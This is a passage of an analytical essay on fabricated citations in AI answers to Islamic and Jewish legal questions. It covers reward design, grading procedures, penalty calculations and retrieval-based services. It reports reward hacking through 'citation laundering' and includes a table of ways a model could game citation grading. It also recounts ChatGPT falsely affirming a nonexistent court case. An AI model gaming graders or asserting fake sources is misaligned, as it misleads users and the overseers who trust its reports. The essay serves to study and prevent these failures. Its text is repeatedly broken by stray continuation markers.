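The models' knowledge was the same in all three cases, so the difference came from the request for sources. This fits Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 recalled often-cited papers much more accurately than little-cited ones. A model that has to name more sources will eventually reach some it recalls poorly.

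Part of the rise comes from the way the study counted, because an answer with more citations is more likely to contain at least one false one. In the analysis of fifteen models, adjusting for the number of citations reduced the request's extra effect on trained models, compared with base models, from an odds ratio of 6.75 to 2.28. The absolute percentages are also uncertain, because when the researcher looked up by hand citations that had been labelled fabricated, about a fifth were real. The models may also have been following instructions without ever having been rewarded for dense citation.

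*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that preference training made evaluators more satisfied with a model's answers but also made unverified claims more frequent on all three tests, by 4% to 56%. These claims lacked evidence but were not false references, so they are only loosely comparable to fabricated citations.

Sahoo and Shenk changed the reward, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* checked the citations, but neither did both. A study could test the third and fourth steps together by training one model twice, with and without a reward for citation count, and then looking up every cited source.

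### Rewarding only citations that pass a check

If a program checked every citation and caught every false one, each of the five extra sources in the example would lose 2.6 points. Several teams have built such checks into the reward. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, a fifth of the reward depends on the quality of each claim's citations. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) has a model answer from numbered passages. A correct citation earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 5. The heaviest penalty, with a weight of 10, is for citing a number that matches no passage, which a program can always detect.

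*HERALD* (2026) studied rewards that require a model to prove it retrieved its evidence, and found that models could exploit them through "citation laundering". Training with a repaired reward improved the overall quality of evidence on two benchmarks, but it did not make laundering less common in the model's ordinary answers, and accuracy fell in at least one test.

*DR Tulu* (2025) describes a training run for research models in which the developers used a citation reward for 650 steps. Halfway through the run, they switched it off for one copy of the model and left it on for another. The copy without the reward averaged 61.2 on four tests and the copy with it averaged 60.6, so the reward did not cause the later gains. But both copies had already trained with the reward, and the average measures the quality of whole answers, not the number of false citations.

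A better reward can also make errors easier to catch. In a further test, Wen and colleagues trained models with a more accurate reward instead of the flawed one, and wrong answers from these models misled human evaluators far less often. The doubts about the study's training setup also apply to this comparison.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) analyzes a limit of automatic checks on mathematical proofs. In its setting, a model must either prove a statement or declare that no proof exists. A checker can confirm a valid proof, but when a proof fails, the checker cannot distinguish an honest attempt at a provable statement from a bluff about an unprovable one, so both must receive the same reward.

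A reward based only on searching a library for a cited responsum has the same problem, because it can't distinguish an invented ruling from a real one that the library lacks. Penalising every citation the search fails to find discourages the model from citing rare but genuine sources, while letting them all pass rewards it for inventing rulings. Whoever designs the grading has to decide how large the penalties should be.

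### A prediction for religious answers

*From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) is the closest training study on religious questions. Its training set has 5,000 examples in Arabic and English, each with a question drawn from canonical texts and a reference answer. During training, a language model scored each generated answer for factual accuracy, clarity, completeness and appropriateness. None of these criteria specifically covers whether a cited source exists, although a strict judge might count an invented source as a factual error.

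Their test has 3,810 short-answer questions, and a language model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Like FiqhQA, the test does not grade the sources, so the study cannot show whether the reward changed the number of false citations.

No published study seems to have changed the reward for citations in religious answers and counted the false citations before and after. The claim that such a reward increases fabrication in these answers is therefore a prediction, supported by the calculation and by partial evidence from other fields. The prediction would be wrong if religious experts give no credit for extra citations, and the researchers in Hou and colleagues' data may have given none.

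If the prediction is right, the effect should depend on the kind of source. In the example, extra citations stop increasing the reward once raters catch more than about 28% of the false ones. A rater with the Quran at hand, or a program that searches it, could easily catch a larger share of false verses. Many raters would catch a smaller share of false citations to responsa and jurists' manuals, which take longer to look up and which models are more likely to get wrong. The same training could then reduce invented verses while increasing invented rulings, and a developer who tested only Quranic citations would conclude that the model had improved.

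## Designing grading so that false citations lose

Adding a doubtful citation raises a model's expected score when graders catch too few false citations or take off too little for those they catch. Catching more of them requires more lookups, which take time and money. Setting a larger penalty takes no extra work, but the penalty also falls on any genuine source that a grader marks as false by mistake. The procedure below therefore relies mainly on lookups and applies the penalty only when a lookup gives a definite result.

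### A grading procedure

1. Extract every citation from the answer, including vague ones such as "the scholars say", and list the claims that need a source.
2. Look up each citation before the expert rater sees the answer.
3. Mark it as found, not found or undecidable, and attach the text of any passage found.
4. Have the expert judge whether each passage supports its claim, and whether the ruling is sound by the standards of the school it follows.
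5. Score the sources and the ruling separately.
6. Give credit when the model honestly says that it cannot name a source.
7. Mix in some known false citations, to measure how many each rater catches.

A test from secular law is useful for the first step. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, call a claim consequential if changing whether it is true would plausibly change what the user does. By this test, "touching hair does not cancel ablution" is consequential, but "ablution is important in Islam" is not.

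An assistant or a program can do most of the lookups. Doing them first leaves the expert's limited time for reading, which requires training in religious law.

A citation counts as "not found" only if the collection is complete enough for its absence to be evidence of fabrication. Otherwise it is undecidable, the same verdict as "unverified" in the earlier checks. Even statute law has undecidable cases. One model in Ovcharov's study cited Article 261 of Ukraine's labour code, which runs to Article 265. The article was in no edition of the register used for checking, and neither were Articles 262 and 264. Article 261 may have been repealed, or the register may have had a gap.

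Graders should also keep a dated copy of the collection. A routine update overwrote Ovcharov's first list within ten weeks, so nobody can repeat the original check.

In the fourth step, a yes-or-no answer is often too crude. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The rule that sets 30 days for ordinary civil appeals is real and relevant, but the next provision allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore include labels for partial support, when a source backs only a narrower claim, and "out of scope", when it does not apply to the user's situation. A ruling for a sick person would be out of scope if cited to a healthy one.

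Scoring the ruling and the citations separately prevents a good ruling from hiding bad sources. If the Purim answer's ruling was right, the answer would get full marks for the ruling and lose marks for all three citations. Training usually needs a single number, but developers can decide how much each score counts toward it.

### Choosing the penalty

By the earlier inequality, adding a citation that is false with probability *p* stops paying once the penalty *c* is larger than:

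c = b(1 − pd) / pd

*b* is the credit for a citation that passes, and *d* is the detection rate. The table uses b = 1 and p = 0.6. The last two columns show the average credit for a genuine source under that penalty if graders wrongly flag 10% or 30% of genuine sources as false.

| Detection rate | Penalty needed | Genuine source, 10% wrongly flagged | Genuine source, 30% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
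| 0.1 | 15.7 | −0.67 | −4.00 |
| 0.3 | 4.6 | +0.44 | −0.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | +0.67 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | +0.81 | +0.44 |

With a detection rate of 0.1, a genuine source has a 90% chance of earning 1 point and a 10% chance of losing 15.7, so it loses 0.67 points on average. A model trained on these scores would score higher by leaving out even sources it can cite reliably, especially obscure ones that graders are more likely to flag. With a detection rate of 0.9, a penalty of just over 0.85 is enough to make false citations lose, and genuine sources still earn points on average.

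The second column assumes that graders never wrongly flag the 40% of added sources that are genuine. If they also flag 10% of those, a penalty of 9 is enough at a detection rate of 0.1, but a genuine source then earns zero on average. These graders flag genuine and false citations equally often, so no penalty can make genuine ones score better on average.

Giving undecidable citations zero points removes much of the harm. Suppose the 30% of genuine sources that graders would have flagged are all missing from the collection. If graders mark them undecidable, a genuine source earns 0.70 points on average, whatever the penalty. An invented source marked undecidable earns zero, so the model gains nothing by inventing it.

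A larger penalty may also have less effect on training than its designer expects. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) examines GRPO, a common training method that samples several answers to a question and compares their scores. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the group contains only two different scores, the division cancels the size of the gap between them. For example, if six of eight answers are right and two are wrong, the right ones count as +0.58 and the wrong ones as −1.73, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 15. Answers with several citations would usually produce more than two different scores, so this cancellation should be weaker for them.

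### Who loses when real sources go missing

Ovcharov's study shows which sources are most likely to be missing. If a list is built from a random share *r* of all recorded citations, a provision that courts have cited *k* times appears in it with probability:

1 − (1 − r)^k

If a list is built from a tenth of the records, a provision cited 50 times has a 99.5% chance of being listed, and one cited once has a 10% chance. This simple model reproduced the scores from Ovcharov's first list to within 0.018 on average. Real lists can also miss whole groups of related provisions. The first list lacked all six articles on liability for customs offences, so an answer that correctly cited those six scored zero.

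Citation-checking programs differ in how they treat a source they cannot find. Liu and colleagues tested several on excerpts from American legal briefs. The excerpts included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free case database, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. With a penalty of 5 points for each citation flagged as false, a correct citation of this kind would score about −3.0 on average with Gemini as the checker and −0.5 with GPT-5.

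These flags would most harm schools and communities whose books are poorly digitised. Nobody seems to have measured how coverage differs between them, but those most affected probably include the Zaydis of Yemen, the Ibadis (a school centred on Oman), jurists who wrote in Malay or Hausa, and rabbis of small communities whose responsa had one short print run. A model trained on these flags would learn that citing them lowers its score. It might then answer a Zaydi's question from Hanafi or Shafi'i books that everyone can search, giving the reader a correctly cited ruling from another school.

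Scoring undecidable sources as zero only reduces this bias, because citing a famous book still scores higher. It also helps if a specialist in the school reviews flags and undecidable marks before they count. If the review corrects nine in ten wrong flags, a 10% rate of wrong flags falls to 1%, and a genuine source scores +0.83 on average even with a penalty of 15.7. Developers can also publish the share of undecidable citations for each school, which would show where the collection most needs new texts.

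### Abstention and a stated confidence threshold

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a guess never does worse than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question itself. The model is told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct one earns 1, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model's answer has probability *q* of being right, its expected score is:

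q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when *q* is above *t*, so below the threshold it is better to abstain. Researchers have written the rule in three ways that lead to the same decision. The table shows them for a threshold of 75%. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but the formula gives 3.)

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
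|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| The same, scaled down | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

In the earlier example of 100 responsa, guessing the 40 unknown numbers raised a model's score from 60 to 62. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong number, each guess loses 2.8 points on average, so guessing lowers the score from 60 to −52.

The threshold *t* works as stated only if graders catch every wrong answer. If they catch a fraction *d* of wrong answers, the model scores best by answering whenever its confidence is above 1 − (1 − t)/d. A stated threshold of 75% works like one of 50% if graders catch half of the false citations. If they catch a quarter, it works like a threshold of zero, and the model scores best by always guessing.

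*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses the scaled-down version, notes that the rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that it knows its chance of being right. Stating the rule may also not change behaviour much. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. According to Moon, four leading models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they scored worse than a model that always abstains.

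Training seems to work better than instructions alone. In their study, He and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Large penalties could then destabilise training, so the team gradually scaled down the scores for high thresholds. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, their smaller model's abstention rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target on average. The tests covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, so they do not show whether a model can judge its own memory of a responsum.

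Graders can give too much credit for abstention, because a model that always abstains never cites a false source. A model can often abstain from just part of a religious answer. It might state the Shafi'i rule on touching and say that it cannot give a page in *al-Majmu'*. The expert can mark the rule as usual and score the missing reference as zero. If a question presupposes a source that does not exist, a model that says so deserves full marks.

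### Planting known false citations

To set a penalty for false citations, graders need to know what share of them is detected. They can measure this by planting false citations in answers whose other citations they have already checked.

Liu and colleagues tested programs this way, using 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed before 2022, when few lawyers used chatbots. They planted errors in half of the excerpts. Some citations pointed to no case, and others combined one case's name with another's reference. Others had the wrong page, a quotation with one or two words replaced by synonyms, or a false statement of what the court decided. When they changed a case's name or reference, they changed it throughout the brief so that a checker could not find the error by comparing two mentions.

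Planted errors have to be as convincing as real ones. Ovcharov trained a small model to tell correct legal citations from corrupted ones, and it was right 99.7% of the time. But some of the fake article numbers were between 9000 and 9999, and all the texts came from fixed templates, so the model could succeed without knowing any law. Likewise, a rater needs little knowledge of Jewish law to spot "Pesachim 200a", a page that doesn't exist. A better planted error changes a responsum's number to that of a real responsum on another subject, or credits a Hanafi opinion to a Shafi'i book.

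Deliberately planted citations can test the lookup and the expert separately. A citation to an invented book tests whether the lookup catches fabrications. A real passage that does not support its claim will pass the lookup, so it tests whether the expert reads the passage. Adding some genuine but obscure citations shows how often real ones are wrongly flagged.

A small number of planted citations gives only a rough estimate of a rater's detection rate. If a rater catches 8 out of 20, the estimated rate is 40%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. The penalty needed in the example above would then be between 1.6 and 7.8. If the rater catches 40 out of 100, the range for the rate narrows to about 30% to 50%, and the range for the penalty to between 2.3 and 4.6.

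Raters should know that some citations are planted, but not which ones. Knowing this may make them check more carefully than they otherwise would, which helps while the planting continues but makes a trial's results misleading if the planting stops afterward. Developers have to remove the altered answers before training, or the model will learn from them. The original citations also need a careful check, since Liu and colleagues' programs found more than ten mistakes that the lawyers had made.

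### Asking for the text

When courts cannot find a citation, they ask whoever relied on it to produce the text. Israel's Supreme Court did this in early 2025 with an animal rights group that had petitioned against a regulation allowing the killing of stray dogs. According to Ynet's *Supreme Court fines petitioners for relying on AI-generated fake rulings*, Justice Noam Sohlberg asked the group for copies of every ruling it cited. The group produced none, and his own search found nothing. The court dismissed the petition and ordered the group to pay 7,000 shekels (about $1,900) in costs.

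Days earlier, the same court had criticised a lawyer in a family case that began in a religious court. *Landmark Israeli Supreme Court Ruling on AI in Legal Proceedings* (Ravia and Hammer, 2025) reports that she cited 36 cases with nonexistent quotations, taken from a website "recommended by colleagues". It reports that she was challenging a rabbinical court's decision, while The Jerusalem Post's *Supreme court justice calls out lawyer for citing AI-generated 'phantom rulings'* reports that it was a Sharia court's. Either way, the false citations were to civil rulings, so this is not evidence about invented religious sources.

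The rule fails if the text can come from the model that supplied the citation. New York judge P. Kevin Castel documented one such failure in his 2023 decision in *Mata v. Avianca*. A passenger's lawyers had cited several decisions that the airline's lawyers could not find, so the court ordered copies. The passenger's lawyers filed what they said were excerpts of all but one of the decisions, but ChatGPT had written both the excerpts and the citations. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the main case, *Varghese*, was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in two legal databases.

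The excerpts looked like court decisions in some ways, with judges' names and docket numbers, but the court's own records disproved *Varghese*. The clerk of the court that had supposedly decided the case confirmed that it was not a genuine ruling and that no party of that name had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010. The docket number and the reference to the printed law reports belonged to other cases. The invented decision also cited decisions that did not exist.

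A chatbot can also invent a passage of a responsum or, as GPT-4o did for Yılmaz, a hadith with a famous chain of transmission. A grader who asks for the text therefore has to get it from a source independent of the model, such as a printed edition, a library scan or the issuing body's own archive. The model's quotation is useful only for comparison with that copy.

Asking for the text moves the work to whoever relies on the citation. Courts have good reason to want this. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) quotes the state's chief justice as saying that time spent on fabricated arguments takes time from other cases. But the rule also favours people with access to good libraries. Barnea Jaffa Lande's *Israeli Supreme Court Steps Up Sanctions for Unchecked Use of AI Products* notes that most Israeli rulings are in subscription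 databases. Someone citing a genuine responsum from a rare book might also be unable to produce the text, so the grader should treat a failure to produce it as undecidable unless they can search a complete collection.

Courts have also raised their penalties. Barnea Jaffa Lande reports that Israel's Supreme Court fined one unrepresented litigant 500 shekels in May 2025 and another 5,000 that December. Liu and colleagues found that US filings with fabricated citations were still increasing despite harsher sanctions. But chatbot use has grown too, so the penalties may have had some effect.

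### How a model can get around the grading

A model trained on these scores may learn ways to raise them without citing better sources. Graders can detect most of these methods by tracking a few metrics during training.

| What the model does | How it shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Cites real passages that do not support its claims | More citations found, but fewer judged to support their claims | Penalise a clear mismatch as heavily as an invention |
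| Attributes claims vaguely ("the scholars say") | Fewer citations with a book and place, more without | Treat a vague attribution as no source |
| Cites fewer sources than the ruling needs | More consequential claims without a source | Score sources per claim, not per citation |
| Cites only famous, searchable books | Minor authors and smaller schools disappear from the notes | Compare the notes with those in human rulings |
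| Abstains on almost everything | High abstention even on well-known sources | Include questions with easily found sources |

A model is most likely to switch to citing real sources that don't support its ruling, because any real responsum will pass a search for whether the source exists. If graders penalize these citations less than invented ones, they encourage the switch. But the penalty should apply only to clear mismatches, such as the responsum on electricity in the Purim case. The specialists in the IslamicEval competition often disagreed about whether a passage answered a question, so a heavy penalty in disputed cases would punish the model for the raters' disagreements.

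Ovcharov's study shows how a system that cites less can look more accurate. The system that searched court decisions before answering scored highest on both lists, but it also cited nothing in 21 of its 100 answers, compared with 6 to 9 for the other models. Under the study's definition, an answer without citations would score a perfect 1, although the published averages exclude such answers. Scoring each claim avoids this problem, because an unsupported claim gets no points for sourcing.

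### Checking by people, programs or both

Liu and colleagues' test gives the best comparison of programs. Their excerpts usually contained about two case citations.

| Checker | Errors caught | Flags that were correct | Work per excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% | One reply |
| GPT-5 with search | 84.4% | 40.8% | 15.3 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with search | 62.8% | 76.1% | 15.4 searches or other tool calls |

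With search, GPT-5 caught more errors, but most of its flags were wrong. False citations may be rarer in real use than in this test, in which case an even larger share of flags would be wrong. GPT-5 also caught only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free copies of court decisions often lack the printed page numbers. Page numbers in jurists' manuals would also be hard to check, because editions differ. The study did not time people on the same excerpts, so it cannot show whether they would have done better.

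People can ask a library for a book, read a bad scan and notice that a number comes from another edition. But they are slow, and they skip checks when time is short. Checking 1,000 answers with eight citations each takes 400 hours at three minutes per lookup. If a program could settle 85% of the citations (a made-up figure), people would have 1,200 left to check, which would take 60 hours. An expert would still have to read the passages found, because no program tested so far can be trusted to judge on its own whether a passage supports the claim it is cited for. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest letting a model propose these judgements at low cost, with an expert confirming them wherever a mistake could do serious harm.

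A mixed system works best if programs and people each check the citations they are good at checking. A program can compare Quranic verses and well-known hadith with the source text, and send every mismatch and every missing source to a person before any penalty applies. It can also send a random sample of the citations it passed, so that a person can catch false ones it missed. Responsa and minor jurists' manuals should go straight to people who know where to find the books, and checking these will probably take most of the budget.

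## Making the model answer from a fixed library

*Retrieval* is meant to limit a model's citations to texts it has been given. A program searches a collection and gives the model the passages it finds, so the model can work from them instead of recalling a volume number that may have appeared only once in its training text. With that limit, graders would have fewer citations to look up.

### From a question to a linked answer

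Suppose a man's uncle has died abroad, and he asks whether he may say the funeral prayer for him at home. The Kuwaiti encyclopedia behind the FiqhQA test has an entry on this, which *Sacred or Synthetic?* gives in English. Abu Hanifa and Malik held that Islamic law does not prescribe the prayer for an absent person, while al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal held that it does. A service with strict retrieval would handle the question in six steps:

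1. The operator chooses a library and cuts it into passages, storing each with its book, volume and page.
2. A search program compares the question with the passages. Many systems use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, so an English question can match an Arabic entry.
3. The program gives the model the closest few passages, each with a label such as P1.
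4. The model writes an answer and puts a label after every claim that needs a source.
5. A program rejects any label that it did not hand out. It prints the reference from the library's own records, so the model never writes a page number itself.
6. If no passage is close enough to the question, the service replies that it found nothing or refers the user to a scholar.

The fifth step is what prevents invented references. Its effect on the other kinds of false citation varies.

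| Kind of false citation | Effect of enforced links | How it can still occur |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent work or passage | Removes it from the references | The model names a book in its text without a label |
| False grade or chain | Removes it if the program prints the stored grade and chain | The library's record is wrong |
| Altered wording | None, unless a program pastes in the stored text | The model misquotes or mistranslates the passage |
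| Misattribution | Fixes the book and page | The model credits a view in the passage to the wrong jurist or school |
| Unsupporting citation | None | The model links a claim to a passage that does not support it |

The encyclopedia entry names four jurists in a few lines, so a model could link to the right page and still credit al-Shafi'i's view to Malik.

Missing context is harder to notice. The Prophet once said the funeral prayer for the Negus, the ruler of Abyssinia, who had died far away. If the search returned only the hadith about this, the model could quote it correctly, link to it, and conclude that anyone may do the same. But Abu Hanifa and Malik regarded that prayer as a privilege of the Prophet alone. A Hanafi reader would therefore get a genuine source and a ruling that his school rejects. The same can happen when a program cuts off a passage before the author rejects the view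 he is describing.

A library of fatwas also contains second-hand citations. If a mufti quotes al-Nawawi with the wrong page number, the model may repeat the error, and its link will lead to the fatwa rather than to al-Nawawi's book.

Models can misjudge what a text supports even when they have all of it. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested seven models on 3,396 short claims about decisions of the New York Court of Appeals. The models were given the full decisions and had to say whether each one supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The best were right up to 97% of the time, but models still accepted some unsupported claims. Missing support was harder for them to detect than a direct contradiction, and they did worst on claims with a plausible citation that the decision did not contain. A language model wrote most of the claims for the test, so the errors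 may differ from those in real chatbot answers.

### Experiments with and without a library

The fairest comparison tests the same model with and without a library. Bhatia and colleagues did this on IslamicFaithQA, their test of short-answer questions, using the Quran as the library. In one version with the library, a program fetched the five verses closest to the question. In the other, which they call *agentic*, the model could search several times and read more verses before answering.

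*Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system built on Fanar, the Qatari model. The system sorts each question into one of nine types and sends it to a suitable tool. One tool copies verses exactly from a stored text, another searches legal documents, and others calculate inheritance shares and *zakat*, the obligatory alms. The evaluation used FatwaQA, a set of 2,000 Arabic questions on Islamic law and finance, as well as IslamicFaithQA. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

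| Test and model | No library | One search | Repeated search or several tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| IslamicFaithQA, Fanar-2-27B (Bhatia and colleagues) | 48.7 | 51.5 | 57.3 |
| IslamicFaithQA, Qwen3-4B after extra training (Bhatia and colleagues) | 30.8 | 38.9 | 48.9 |
| IslamicFaithQA, Fanar (Abbas and colleagues) | 48.2 | – | 65.4 |
| FatwaQA, Fanar (Abbas and colleagues) | 44.5 | – | 65.1 |

A single search raised Fanar's score by only about three points in Bhatia and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that the search often missed the right verses. Their search program scored only 0.138 out of 1 on the Quran questions from the IslamicEval competition. Searching again gives the model more chances to find the verse, though Qwen took nearly seven times as long to answer this way.

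The extra searches also made the model abstain less often. Bhatia and colleagues examined 36 questions that the model answered correctly only with repeated searches. With a single search, it declined to answer 24 of them and answered the other 12 wrongly.

A language model marked each answer against a reference answer, so none of these percentages measures false citations. The marking model agreed with human markers on 79% of a sample of 200. Such marking can miss problems with citations, as one of Bhatia and colleagues' examples shows. Qwen was asked when the time for the dawn prayer begins. After a single search, it confused dawn with sunrise. After several, it correctly answered "true dawn" and cited Quran 2:187, and the marking model accepted the answer. That verse tells people who are fasting to stop eating when dawn becomes distinct, but it does not mention the dawn prayer, so a strict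 grader might decide that it does not support the answer.

Specialised tools can add their own errors. Fanar-Sadiq's sorting program classified 90.1% of 700 test questions correctly, so about one in ten went to the wrong tool. On multiple-choice inheritance questions, the system scored 72.2%, while GPT-5 alone scored 93.0%. Abbas and colleagues think the calculator may often have found the right shares before the system picked the wrong option.

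Other researchers have built systems specifically for fatwas. Abbas and colleagues report that Aftina and FARSIQA, both from 2025, improve their answers by re-ranking the texts they find or by refining the search in several rounds. They object that such systems treat nearly every question as a search, even when it calls for a calculation.

*NEBRAS* (Al-Huwari, 2025) describes a system that searches fatwas from Islamweb, a large Qatari site. The Palestinian fatwa authority accepted nine of the system's answers and seven of GPT-4o's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

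### An assistant told to use only al-Bukhari

Telling a model to stay within a library is much weaker than enforcing links. In *Generative AI for Islamic Texts*, El Ganadi, Aftar and colleagues used GPT Builder, OpenAI's tool for customising ChatGPT, to make an assistant called Bukhari GPT. They uploaded al-Bukhari's *Sahih* and told the assistant to use nothing else, and to give a standard reply saying so if no text answered the question.

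Bukhari GPT still invented hadith references, gave wrong numbers, and sometimes answered when it should have given the standard reply. El Ganadi and colleagues blame this partly on GPT Builder, which sometimes failed to read the uploaded file, so the assistant answered from its training data instead. Users could not have known this from the answer.

They then built EMAN, a system that searches the hadith by embedding and gives the model only those whose similarity to the question is above a set level. If none reaches that level, the system gives the standard reply. The table shows results on 50 questions. Precision is normally the share of returned items that are right, and recall is the share of right items that the system returns.

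| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| EMAN | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Bukhari GPT | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

By these definitions, about a third of what EMAN returned was still wrong. On a second set of prompts, about fabricated hadith, El Ganadi and colleagues report that EMAN was 100% accurate. GPT-4 scored 72% with instructions alone, and worked examples did not improve its score. EMAN's cautious threshold sometimes excluded relevant hadith.

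The figures are only a rough guide because the sample is small and the combined score that El Ganadi and colleagues give for Gemini is inconsistent with its precision and recall.

### Services in use

Ansari Chat, a Sunni assistant unrelated to the researcher Ansari, has been tested by outsiders. Its developers, Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), report in *Ansari* that it has had more than 140,000 conversations since June 2023. The model can search the Quran, collections of hadith, a roughly 18,000-page encyclopedia of Islamic law, and commentary on the Quran. The developers instruct it to cite only what it finds and to admit uncertainty. But after ten searches, the program makes it write the best answer it can from the results so far, whereas a stricter service might refuse to answer.

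Elmahjub and colleagues ran their IslamicLegalBench test on the assistant. The other models in the table answered from memory.

| | Correct | "Hallucinated" | False premises accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari Chat, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.5% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.7% | 21.3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 19.2% | 8% |

The assistant accepted only 2 of 51 false premises. Otherwise its library seems to have made little difference, probably because the test asks what particular legal manuals contain, and an encyclopedia rarely reproduces them in full. The comparison is not exact, because each row uses a different model. An earlier version of Ansari Chat built on Claude answered 66.9% correctly, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, though it may have used a different version of Claude.

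The developers' own test during Ramadan gave a better result, with no hallucinations in 34 answers. With a sample that small, the true hallucination rate could still be as high as about 8%. Kadous and colleagues themselves say the result is no guarantee.

The published figures for two institutional services come from their operators. Muhammadiyah, Indonesia's second-largest Islamic organisation, launched ChatHPT on 5 November 2025 after a three-month trial. The assistant searches the organisation's own rulings and fatwas and links each answer to the original text. Berita Harian's *ChatHPT Muhammadiyah* reports about 13,000 questions during the trial, rising to 50,756 by the day after the launch. Muhammadiyah says it tested the answers' accuracy during the trial, but the article gives no results.

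Qatar's Ministry of Endowments and Islamic Affairs offers Fatwa Chat through WhatsApp and Telegram. It searches more than 400,000 fatwas from Islamweb and passes new or complex questions to human muftis. At a forum in July 2026, a ministry official claimed that 99% of users were satisfied, according to IslamOnline, which helped organise the event. He also said that the partnership with Fanar protects users from invented information. It is unclear whether Fatwa Chat uses Fanar-Sadiq, whose users liked 77.4% of the 6,441 answers they rated.

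User satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy. In the Search Arena votes, people favored answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones.

For Jewish law, the evidence is again mostly anecdotal. Danielle Sobkin, in an opinion piece for J. Weekly, describes Rebbe.io, an experimental service that draws on digitised Jewish texts. She asked it whether she could walk through a hallway with motion-sensor lights on the Sabbath, when many observant Jews avoid switching on lights. Within nine seconds, it produced a 327-word answer that gave three possible grounds for permission and advised her to consult an Orthodox rabbi. Sobkin did not check its sources. A friend who had asked the same question told her that she never consulted a rabbi because "the AI answer was good enough". Advice to consult a rabbi may therefore have little effect on users who have already read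 a ruling.

### The choice of library is a choice of authority

An operator who chooses a library also decides whose law the user will get. By its own account, ChatHPT has 928 pages of rulings and fatwas, 1,222 on legal theory, and 2,302 on people, institutions and terms, and it gives the views of the Shafi'i, Hanafi or other schools only if a Muhammadiyah fatwa mentions them. Someone who asks about smoking will get Muhammadiyah's 2010 ruling that it is forbidden, and might never find out from ChatHPT that many other jurists have discouraged smoking without forbidding it.

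A narrow library makes answers more likely to be consistent, gives a grader one standard to apply, and leaves the model fewer chances to mix up schools. It suits members of Muhammadiyah who want their own organisation's view. But Berita Harian reports that many users are not members, and that the organisation sees the service as a way to encourage them to join. These users need to know that they are getting one organisation's position.

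A service with a wider library can still favour one school or tradition. Ansari Chat's instructions are to present the main positions fairly, yet its answers leaned towards the Shafi'i school in a separate test of Islamic knowledge. Its instructions also place it in the Sunni tradition, so a Shi'i user may get answers that don't follow his own school. Similarly, Sobkin says that digitised Jewish texts include far more Ashkenazi writing than work by Sephardi or Mizrahi authors or by women.

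When Sunni schools disagree about an inheritance case, Fanar-Sadiq's calculator shows the different results side by side, such as the Hanafi shares and those of the majority. This is easier for inheritance, where each school's rule gives definite shares, than for a dispute about what a verse means.

### May believers rely on the answers?

Some religious authorities object to the errors in AI answers. Others would object even if every citation were correct.

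Egypt's official fatwa body, Dar al-Ifta, has reportedly forbidden Muslims to rely independently or entirely on AI to interpret the Quran, though the ban does not cover every use of AI for religious questions. According to iAfrica, Dar al-Ifta objected that AI answers may contain errors and unverified material, and that they mix sources that contradict each other or come from unqualified people. A carefully chosen library with perfect citations would address most of these concerns, but not Dar al-Ifta's other objections, that no scholar supervises the process and that a model follows no recognised method of interpretation. A model could cite genuine commentaries and still combine them in a way that no trained commentator would accept.

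Several Muslim writers would let scholars use AI as an aid. *The Sharīʿa Perspective on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* concludes that qualified jurists may use AI, under set conditions, to help derive rulings and write fatwas. Bafadhal (2026), in *Toward a Hybrid Maqāṣid-Based Artificial Intelligence Fatwa*, argues that responsibility must stay with scholars because a program lacks the moral consciousness and grasp of context that a jurist needs. The framework in Ab Razak (2026) adds tags for the authority behind each text, audits by institutions, and referral to accredited muftis.

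Muhammadiyah takes a similar position. Its chairman, Haedar Nashir, welcomed ChatGPT but said its answers are not official fatwas, because only the organisation's council and national conferences can issue those. Better citations would make such a tool more useful but would not give it the authority to issue official fatwas.

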